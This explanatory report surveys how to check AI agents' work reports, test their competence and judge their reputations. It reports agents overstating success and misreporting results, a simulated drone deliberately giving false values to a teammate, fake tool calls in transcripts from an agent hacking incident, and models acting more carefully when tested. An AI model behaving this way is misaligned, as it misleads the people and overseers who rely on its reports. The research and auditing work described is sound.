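| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit and promised the user full results, but the search page still requested only 100 |
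| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check was for the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

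Agents can usually make such claims without inventing work. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under a different branch name, which changed nothing. It then discovered that it had been uploading to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request drew on. It uploaded the work to that copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

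Every test result in that case was real, so a reviewer who reran the tests would have missed the error, which was about where the work had gone. An accounting agent could make the same mistake by correctly reconciling all 1,000 invoices in a copy of the ledger that the payment agent never reads.

After a user challenged a report, sorting out the error took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the average. These figures cover only cases in which the user noticed that something was wrong.

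### Comparing a report with its trace automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which could find such claims before a user relies on them. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the trace that preceded it. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the trace, and returns a verdict with the supporting evidence. It uses the four categories to look for particular mismatches, such as a real test result from an older version of the software.

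The researchers compared it with the same model, which was given the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

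F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. At these scores, FaithDetector missed about 13 of every 100 unfaithful claims, and about nine of every 100 alarms were false. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll". FaithDetector flagged the claim because the code used a "Load more" button, a mismatch that the simple request had missed. One false alarm concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The trace showed that the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because no later step confirmed that the file existed.

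These scores cover only claims the researchers could settle from the trace, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. They also caution against using an imperfect detector as a training signal, because agents might learn to evade it.

A larger difficulty for the furniture maker is that a short report gives a detector little to check. "1,000 invoices reconciled" doesn't mention invoice 417. The detector could look for signs that the agent opened 1,000 invoices, but to find the wrong amount it would have to compare the invoice with the delivery record again. Yang and colleagues recommend more specific reports, in which each claim includes the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. If an accounting agent listed the delivered quantity it had used for each invoice, the hinge error would be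 much easier to find.

A detector also needs the trace, which an outside firm may refuse to share, and traces can be false. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fake tool calls. Signed traces are meant to make later tampering detectable.

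### When the receiver has only the report

In a study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, each agent had private information, and no agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The runs covered 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation, and the researchers sorted the failures into 20 kinds under four headings: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. The verification failures include treating another agent's account of the evidence as the evidence itself, and noticing a contradiction without acting on it.

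Some false claims in these runs were honest mistakes. One group of agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one of them could reach the web. Its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so it told the others that it had no usable access, and the group failed the task. The agent had not tried an ordinary command-line request, which worked for an agent with the same access in another run. Its report shows no sign of deceit, and a teammate might have rescued the task by asking what it had tried.

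Claims from an agent with opposing interests deserve more suspicion, but they didn't always get it. In a dispute over a $428 purchase, the seller's agent told the payment platform's agent that the parcel had arrived and that its destination matched the order. The buyer's agent gave a different tracking number and reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The platform's agent noticed that the tracking numbers conflicted and refused to pay the seller. But it accepted the seller's statement about the destination, even though the record the seller had filed showed a different postal code from the one on the order. It held the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

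Agents sometimes repeated calculations, and they carried out checks that a procedure required. The researchers labeled most of the runs with automated tools and verified the consequential labels by hand, so they may have missed cases where an agent rechecked a source without being told to.

An agent may have a reason to misreport even when it shares a goal with the receiver. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* with two simulated drones exploring a grid whose cells were each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. The first drone knew the values and reported them to the second, which had no other way to learn them and chose its cell first. Both had instructions to maximize the team's score first and then their own.

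The first drone misreported values in all eight runs. Of the 128 values it passed on, 72 (56.25%) were false. The most common changes, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, could help it get the better cell. In one round, it described a cell worth 2 as worth 1 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2, so the second drone took the worse cell and left the better one for the first. The team scored three points, the same as if the drones had swapped cells, so its total didn't reveal the false report.

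Huang and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic, which is plausible because the first drone had the correct values. But their measure counts every mismatch, including any that didn't benefit the drone. Eight runs of a small game also can't show how often commercial agents would behave this way. Still, ordinary businesses can have similar incentives. An accounting firm that charges per invoice wants the ledger to be right, but it spends less if its agent opens 600 invoices and reports opening 1,000.

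## Testing whether an agent is competent at a given task

A work report comes only after the job, so the furniture maker would like *competence evidence* before it hands over 1,000 invoices. This is evidence that a particular agent, in a particular configuration, does a particular kind of task correctly. The easiest place to look is public benchmarks, the standard tests AI companies use to compare their models.

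### Why a general score is weak evidence

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of it. Epoch also tested these two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 also averaged 17 points more than Astra, a large gap that their index scores gave no reason to expect.

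*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round, Epoch scored each piece of work by the share of rubric items it satisfied, using the rubric it would apply to a person. At 100%, Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which counts as failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

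An index is an average, so it can hide large differences between kinds of work. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but calls it bad at software engineering.

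Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than ordinary work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks built from paid digital work and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but not to show that AI can take over a whole profession. A benchmark version of the invoice job would probably leave out the handwritten corrections and the promised replacement parts.

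A general score can still help a company shortlist agents, but the company then has to test them on the task itself, as Epoch did with basic chart-making. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from its evaluation and now partly automates it.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try, but someone who plans to delegate to an agent every day needs to know how often it gets a task right on every try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Each of 18 models answered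 every question six times.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of its six runs. Its single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and only five of them avoid the wrong one, so the chance that four runs are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. In general, with c correct runs out of six, the chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this figure across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

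| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every answer must be right. The two leaders also ranked in the opposite order on Epoch's work tasks, where Fable 5.2 was well ahead.

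About half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. A tester can find the second kind by repeating a question, but needs a wide range of questions to find the first. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in 324 runs, so a tester who had used only those three would have thought the models nearly flawless.

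Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development, so the percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn. For delegation, the difference between the two columns matters more than the percentages in either one.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the furniture maker takes 20 old invoices for which it knows the right amounts, and the accounting agent gets all 20 right. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

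(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than a handful of trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The agent's true error rate may well be much lower than the bound, but an agent that gets 13.9% of invoices wrong would still pass a 20-invoice test one time in 20, and would then make about 139 errors in the full batch. To bring the bound down to 1%, the furniture maker needs 299 correct results in a row. If the agent makes one mistake, the number of trials needed rises to 473.

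Even a failure rate of 1% means about ten wrong invoices in 1,000. To show that the agent would get only about one wrong, the company would need 2,995 trials without an error, about three times as many invoices as in the job. A test of realistic size can therefore weed out poor agents, but it can't show that an agent is good enough to work unchecked.

These figures hold only if the test cases resemble the real work, but in that case most of them will be easy. About 97% of invoices are in order, so an agent that approves every invoice without reading it has a 54% chance of passing a test of 20 random ones. The furniture maker should add a good number of invoices with known errors and report the results for the two groups separately. It needs both groups because an agent that disputed every invoice would get a perfect score on the faulty ones.

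The formula also assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. The runs covered 21 tasks, which works out at three runs each. The model passed 20 of the tasks at least once, so three of its five failures must have come from the one task it never solved. If all 63 runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 16%. The uncertainty for a new Rails task is larger, because the model was tested on only 21 different tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed 57 runs, and a difference of one run is too small to rank the two models.

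Choosing the best of several agents creates another bias. Suppose five agents each get 10% of invoices wrong, and the furniture maker gives each of them the 20-invoice test. There is a 48% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If the company hires that agent and looks only at its result, it will think the agent is more accurate than the others. The same bias arises when a vendor repeats a test until its agent passes and publishes only the last attempt.

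### Tasks with many steps

If a task has ten steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Success rate per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To finish ten steps 95% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each. By the formula above, establishing that rate for a step would take 598 trials without a failure.

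The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Kelly and colleagues checked this for their question families by multiplying the scores of the four questions as if they were unrelated. This predicted that Gemini 4 Carbon would get 77.4% of families entirely right, and it got 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, the prediction was between 1.9 and 7.8 points too low. Independence was a fair approximation for these separate questions, but the steps of a job affect each other more. If the accounting agent reads the wrong column of the delivery record at the start, it may get every later row wrong, or it may notice the problem at the third row and go back. Testing the whole task accounts for both possibilities, while multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only a rough estimate.

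Compounding also affects how to interpret the "time horizon", a widely used measure of agents' abilities. According to Zhu and Cai, Kwa and colleagues define it as the time people need for tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. Zhu and Cai point out that many uses require a higher success rate and that a long horizon does not mean an agent can safely work unattended for that long. If failures are equally likely at every moment of a task, an agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 36 minutes.

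### What a test record should contain

Someone who wants to rely on another person's test has to know what the tester did. For the accounting agent, a useful record might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task specification | Compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then enter the amount owed |
| Source of test cases | 400 invoices drawn at random from last year's, plus 100 with known errors |
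| Number of trials | One run on each of the 500 invoices, with no earlier attempts |
| Scoring | The amount must match, to the cent, a figure on which two bookkeepers agreed |
| Severity of failures | Three wrong amounts: two off by less than €10, one overpayment of €1,530 |
| Side effects | No changes outside the 500 rows |
| Exact model and tools | Model version, reasoning setting, instructions, ledger software |
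| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| Tester | The furniture maker's auditor |

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the agent's ability does. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects. Its successor scored 65% in Epoch's evaluation, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Epoch gave a model credit for each part of a task it did well.

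A test also needs a rule for scoring refusals and technical failures. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because none of their questions calls for one. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Opus 5.5's score for getting all 16 tries right from 63.0% to 67.4%. For a company that needs its invoices done by 18:00, an agent that refuses has also failed, though it has done less damage than one that enters a wrong amount.

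It is useful to record the severity of each failure because two agents with the same failure rate may expose the furniture maker to very different losses. Kelly and colleagues found that 40% of model failures on their questions were near misses, meaning the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Miscounting hinges by one costs the company €8.50, but one wrong digit in a bank account number could send the whole payment to a stranger.

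An agent can also complete its task and damage something else on the way. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports results from a test that starts a small simulated company, gives the agent an office request and scores only the data the agent leaves behind, ignoring its reply. This catches an agent that reports success without having done the work. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the human-resources tasks, at 43%. To detect side effects, the tester also has to check data that should have stayed the same, as the benchmark AppWorld does. A similar test on the furniture maker's ledger would have to check rows outside the batch. Another agent would also have to be writing to those rows during the test, because otherwise the lost update that erased the twelve payments could not occur.

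The record should include the reasoning setting as well as the model and tools. Many models let users choose how much they reason before answering, and a lower setting saves money. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right for 67.6% of families at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. If the accounting firm publishes the first figure but runs the agent at the low setting, it will badly mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate.

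Who runs a test matters because the tester also chooses the cases, the scoring rule and which of the agent's attempts to publish. The accounting firm has a reason to make choices that favor the agent. The furniture maker doesn't, but it may have only its own invoices to test with.

### How test results lose their value

Even a careful test measures an agent only at one time and on one set of inputs, and the inputs may change before the agent does. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that was different. An accounting agent could make a similar mistake if a hinge supplier began to list deliveries in boxes. The agent might keep reading the number as a count of single hinges, even if it had scored perfectly on last year's invoices.

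The model behind an agent may change after the agent has been tested, sometimes without its users choosing to change it. After Kelly and colleagues had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to develop their questions, Google retired it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers had to leave the older model out of their results. Anyone who had tested an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash would have had test results for a model the agent no longer used.

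An update that improves a model on average can make a particular configuration worse. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right for 92.4% of families, up from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. At low effort, the newer model scored 74% or less, down from about 81%, so a company that used that setting to save money would have got worse results after upgrading. The furniture maker should repeat its test whenever the model, the settings or the tools change, and keep the old test cases so that it can compare the results.

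Keeping old cases creates a risk of leaks, however. If test questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. To reduce this risk, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. A test is harder to keep private when the agent belongs to someone else, because any invoice the furniture maker gives to the accounting firm's agent also reaches the firm. If the firm then adjusts its agent until it handles those invoices correctly, a second test on them mostly shows that the adjustment worked. The furniture maker can reuse its cases to check whether anything has stopped working, but it needs new invoices to make a new estimate of the failure rate.

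Finally, an agent may behave differently when someone is testing it. A batch of 20 old invoices in an otherwise idle ledger looks little like a normal day's work, and a model that detects this may work more carefully than usual. The operator could also send suspected tests to a stronger, more expensive model, so the customer would need separate proof that the tested model is the one doing the work. More trials of the same sort won't remove this bias, since they all share it.

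The furniture maker can reduce the problem by testing on live work. Each month, a bookkeeper could reconcile some randomly chosen invoices by hand, without telling the agent or its operator which ones, and compare the amounts with the agent's. Planting fake invoices in the batch would also work, but it is riskier because the payment agent will pay any still marked "approved" at 18:00.

### Testing a whole platform

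A record of correct answers covers only part of a service that lasts for months. The client also has to be able to commission the work, change the requirements and get help when something breaks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateEval*, propose a way to test the platforms on which people build and run agents that serve outside clients. An engineer might use such a platform to set up an agent that takes on programming jobs and follows the engineer's own methods. The proposal covers eight dimensions:

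| Dimension | What the test would examine |
|---|---|
| Ease of creation and management | Whether people of different backgrounds can set up and run an agent |
| Service discovery and matching | Whether clients can find and hire a suitable one |
| Delivery quality | Whether the work is correct, complete, usable and as agreed |
| Expertise inheritance | Whether the owner's data and methods give the agent usable abilities |
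| Service continuity | Whether later work respects earlier promises and versions |
| Learning and improvement | Whether permitted feedback improves performance on new tasks |
| Reliability and governance | Whether the platform handles permissions, data, human intervention and exceptions reliably |
| Efficiency and value | What each party puts in and gets out |

Evaluators test the agent on deliverables, such as a file of working code or a finished report. Before the agent starts, they write an acceptance specification that sets out what the agent must deliver, to whom and by when, what materials and human help it may use, which conditions it must meet, and who will check those conditions and on what evidence. They then split a broad request into checkable parts, as in contract-first decomposition. For a research report, a program could check the calculations while a qualified reviewer judges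 whether the sources support the conclusions. Afterwards, the evaluators compare the complete report with the original request, because a report can pass every check without answering the client's question.

Li and colleagues also distinguish poor work from poor evidence. The work is incomplete if the delivered package lacks a required file, but the evidence is insufficient if the evaluators failed to save a record they needed. In that case, the evaluators may not rescale the remaining checks so that they add up to a perfect score. A delivery that clearly misses a necessary condition fails whatever else it contains, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for a critical safety violation.

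Some failures appear only over time, so the proposal also includes tracking a service across tasks. To handle a request on day 50, an agent may have to consider an agreement from day 3, a change of permissions on day 20 and a dispute on day 45. An agent that did each job well in isolation could still break the agreement.

The evaluators would also record the model, tools and other technical arrangements behind each result, but would give no points for them. They would record any human help too. Otherwise, a platform whose staff quietly corrected its agents' mistakes would appear to have very competent agents, and the quality might drop once the platform had more clients than its staff could handle.

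Li and colleagues have designed *DelegateEval* but have not yet built its dataset, test environment or common scoring rules, and they have no results for any platform. It covers only agents that represent individuals, which excludes the accounting firm. The furniture maker could still use the acceptance specification. If it had stated in advance that the ledger must show the amount owed for the goods received, and that every row outside the batch must keep the other agents' changes, the €10,200 on invoice 417 and the twelve erased payments would both have counted as failures.

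## Track records, reputation scores and credentials

The furniture maker can't run thousands of trials on every agent it might hire, so it may want to rely on what others say or have recorded about them. The first description usually comes from the agent's own operator. In A2A, this description is the *agent card*, a file that names the provider and lists the agent's skills, network address and login methods.

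### What a signed agent card shows

For each skill, an agent's A2A card gives a name, a description, tags and perhaps some sample requests. As Ghumare points out, A2A doesn't define what skills mean beyond that, so two agents with the tag "reconciliation" may do different jobs. The card doesn't have to include evidence of how well the agent performs each skill.

The operator can sign the card. The operator's software puts the text into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and computes a signature with a private key. The furniture maker's software puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the content since the card was signed, the check fails. This stops an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work.

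A forger can still write a new card and sign it with a different key, so the furniture maker has to know which key belongs to the accounting firm. It can then use the signature to check who made the claims, but not whether they are true.

Few companies publish agent cards so far. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 20,185 web hosts from a catalog of programming interfaces and found that 65 providers had a card. Only ten of those cards met all the structural requirements of the A2A format.

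Choosing an agent by its own claims can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those three claimed the highest quality, so a program that went by claims always picked one of them. Its results averaged 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice. Going by claims did worse than random choice in ten of 36 variations of the simulation, mostly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a lot. A test with three configurations of Claude had a similar result, but it had only ten tasks and the difference was small (8.90 out of 10 against 9.30).

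Choosing agents by verified quality scored 0.95 in the simulation. But the program used each agent's true quality, which in practice a delegator has to estimate from past work.

### Estimating one skill from a track record

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study how to estimate R(i | k), the trust to place in agent i on a task that requires skill k. Ideally, R(i | k) would equal θ(i, k), the agent's true competence at that skill, but the delegator can't observe θ(i, k). The delegator has only n(i, k), the number of such tasks the agent has done, and o(i, k), its average score on them. Xia and Wang consider only tasks whose outcomes a program can check, so each recorded score is reliable, but there may be very few scores.

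When there are few, results on related skills can help. The estimate is a weighted average over all skills j:

estimate(i, k) = Σ W(k, j) · n(i, j) · o(i, j) / Σ W(k, j) · n(i, j)

W(k, j) is the weight that a result on skill j gets in the estimate for skill k. Results on skill k itself always have weight 1.

Suppose the furniture maker is choosing between two agents. Agent A would get 80% of its invoices right and agent B 95%, but the company doesn't know this. It has only these records of correct results:

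| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering suppliers' emails | 196 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Reconciling bank statements | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Reconciling invoices | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Three of the estimators that Xia and Wang compare give very different answers:

| Estimator | Weight of results on other skills | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 for every skill | 89% | 72% |
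| Independent | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Conditional | β for related skills, 0 for the rest | 79% | 89% |

The global estimator picks agent A because A is good at answering emails and has answered many of them. The independent estimator also picks A, on the strength of four invoices. The conditional estimator treats bank statements as related to invoices. With β = 0.1, ten bank statements count as much as one invoice:

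Agent A: (4 + 0.1 × 70) / (4 + 0.1 × 100) = 11 / 14 = 79%

Agent B: (3 + 0.1 × 95) / (4 + 0.1 × 100) = 12.5 / 14 = 89%

Xia and Wang's *adaptive* estimator uses data to determine which skills are related. It multiplies β by the correlation between two skills across all agents, and borrows nothing if the correlation is zero or negative. This requires records from many agents, so it wouldn't work with only A and B.

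### When separate scores help

Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related groups. They measured *regret*, the gap in true competence between the best available agent and the chosen one, averaged over the skills. When the agents differed greatly and had done only one task per skill, the conditional estimator had a regret of 0.107, against 0.176 for the independent one. With more tasks per skill, the two converged. When the agents were similar, a single overall score was good enough. Using results from one skill to judge an unrelated one made the choice slightly worse, a problem the adaptive estimator avoided.

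They then analyzed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, where each agent had done the same 168 tasks in seven apps. The agents combined older models, such as GPT-4o, with different harnesses. Phone, payment and music tasks each had a different best agent. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall score gave a success rate of 48.8%, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 54.2%.

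Some of this gain may be luck. The same runs were used to pick the best agent for each app and to score it, so choosing by app couldn't have scored worse. On a harder set of tasks, with about twice as many runs per agent and app, the average gain fell from four points to one. It rose to between six and nine points when Xia and Wang split the original tasks by difficulty, which left 9 to 12 runs per agent and app. They attribute these differences to how strongly the skills correlate, but luck also has more influence on small samples.

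### How an agent can borrow a reputation

Suppose agent C has never handled an invoice but has reconciled one bank statement correctly. Its conditional estimate for invoices is (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 100%, so it beats agent B. The weight β and the number of bank statements both cancel out, so the furniture maker can't prevent this by lowering β or limiting how many bank statements count.

Xia and Wang call this *laundering* and tested it on the AppWorld data. Their attacker had a perfect record in a note-taking app and no ability or record in the phone app. At any β of 0.05 or more, the conditional estimator chose the attacker for phone tasks, even when its record was a single note-taking task, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The adaptive estimator also failed, because honest agents' scores in the two apps were strongly correlated (0.86). Verifying the record wouldn't have helped, since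 the attacker had done the note-taking task.

The defense that worked was to let an agent borrow from its record in other skills only if it had done at least one task in the skill being scored. The attacker could still get around this after failing one phone task by completing 64 note-taking tasks successfully, but 64 weren't enough after two or more failures. By the same formula, if agent C got one invoice wrong, it would need 84 correct bank statements to overtake agent B.

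But agent C would probably get its first invoice right even if it approved everything unread, and it would then keep its perfect estimate. The furniture maker could require more than one invoice, or rank agents by a lower confidence bound, which accounts for the amount of evidence.

### Outcomes, credentials and conduct

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish *reputation*, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, for which each delegator sets its own threshold. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of what a delegator requires for a risky task. They describe three ways to build a reputation:

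| Design | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger of outcomes | Success or failure, resources used, deadlines and constraints met, and quality as judged by the delegator | An agent can build a good record from easy tasks |
| Signed credentials | Statements by other parties that the agent has a specific skill | The issuer may be wrong or dishonest |
| Measures of conduct | How clearly the agent explains its reasoning and how well it follows safety rules | The explanation may not match how the model reached its answer |

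The ledger is meant to be permanent so that an operator can't delete its agent's failures, but this also makes mistaken entries permanent. If the furniture maker had recorded the invoice job as a success at 11:00, before anyone noticed the €10,200 or the twelve erased payments, that entry would have stayed in the ledger. A usable ledger therefore needs a way to add corrections.

Credentials for specific skills make it harder for an agent to earn a reputation in one skill by doing easy work in another. But the agent can still build its reputation on easy tasks within a skill, such as invoices that contain no errors. Xia and Wang's skill categories also allow this, because they don't treat difficulty as a separate skill. A track record, like a test, should therefore show results on faulty invoices separately, and the delegator should choose the tasks so that the agent can't turn down the hard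 ones.

Measures of conduct could expose an agent that approved invoices without opening them, if the delegator could see the execution trace. A score for clear reasoning is less useful, since a model can write a clear explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Tomašev and colleagues also note that an agent can lose reputation for faithfully carrying out a client's malicious instructions. They want audits to separate such cases from the agent's own failures.

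### False feedback and many identities

Agents already have a public reputation system. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries, lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all registrations and ratings on three networks from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. Of the more than 170,000 registered agents, only 3% to 15%, depending on the network, had a valid registration file and at least one working service address.

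| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers with signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by grouping those whose accounts first received money from the same account. Unrelated people can share a source of funds, so this is evidence of coordination but not proof. If one owner controls a whole group, the owner is carrying out a *Sybil attack*, using many identities to outvote honest participants. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account.

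Averages of these ratings are easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and because the registry accepts almost any number, one more rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but a single extra rating of 100 would still lift the typical agent above 90. With a median instead of an average, an attacker would have to control about half of the ratings, which is still easy because rated agents had only two to seven ratings on average.

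The scales also differ. Some reviewers used the same "review" label for scores out of 5 and out of 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The standard's designers warn against averaging all ratings and expect separate services to assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services exist yet.

The rating format has an optional field for proof of payment. Requiring this proof would exclude reviewers who never paid, but an owner could still pay their own agent from a second account and get most of the money back.

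Limiting the influence of extra identities is harder. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation rule that treats all identities alike can guarantee that Sybil attacks are unprofitable. A rule can avoid this limit by starting from particular agents that the delegator already trusts. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. If honest agents extend only a little trust to a malicious agent, its owner can't draw more trust from them by creating a thousand identities behind it that vouch for each other. This protection depends on honest agents being careful about whom they trust.

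### Agents without a record

A system that gives weight only to established relationships disadvantages honest newcomers. But if it trusts newcomers more readily, an operator can escape a bad record by abandoning the identity and registering again, which researchers call *whitewashing*. Unless the system can link the two identities, it will trust the returning agent as much as a real newcomer.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents little authority at first, capping the value of their transactions and requiring oversight, then relaxing these limits as trust grows. The furniture maker might give a new agent 20 small invoices and have a bookkeeper approve each amount. That keeps the possible loss small even if the agent is an old one under a new name.

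A newcomer could also take a test. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) proposes a verification agent that runs a submitted model on the declared test set in an isolated environment and compares the results with the claimed performance before setting an initial trust score. The score rewards accurate claims, so a model that truthfully claims 60% accuracy could start with as much trust as one that truthfully claims 99%. The test also requires the model's weights, which the accounting firm wouldn't have if its agent ran on a proprietary model.

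### Whether to trust the issuer

Relying on a credential means trusting its issuer, and issuers vouch for very different things. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a skill's author signs a credential that ties the skill to one agent, so another agent can't copy it. The system checks who issued the credential, which agent holds it, and whether the skill fits the agent's permissions. The paper concludes that "an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess", but while these checks can show that the accounting agent has an approved reconciliation skill installed, they can't show how often it reconciles an invoice correctly.

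A credential can also contain test results. An example in *AgentDID* (2026) gives an agent's overall score on a named version of a benchmark, separate scores for planning and tool use, a link to the full report, and a hash that identifies the test data. A delegator can look up what the issuer tested, but the furniture maker couldn't learn much from a high planning score about how well the agent handles invoices.

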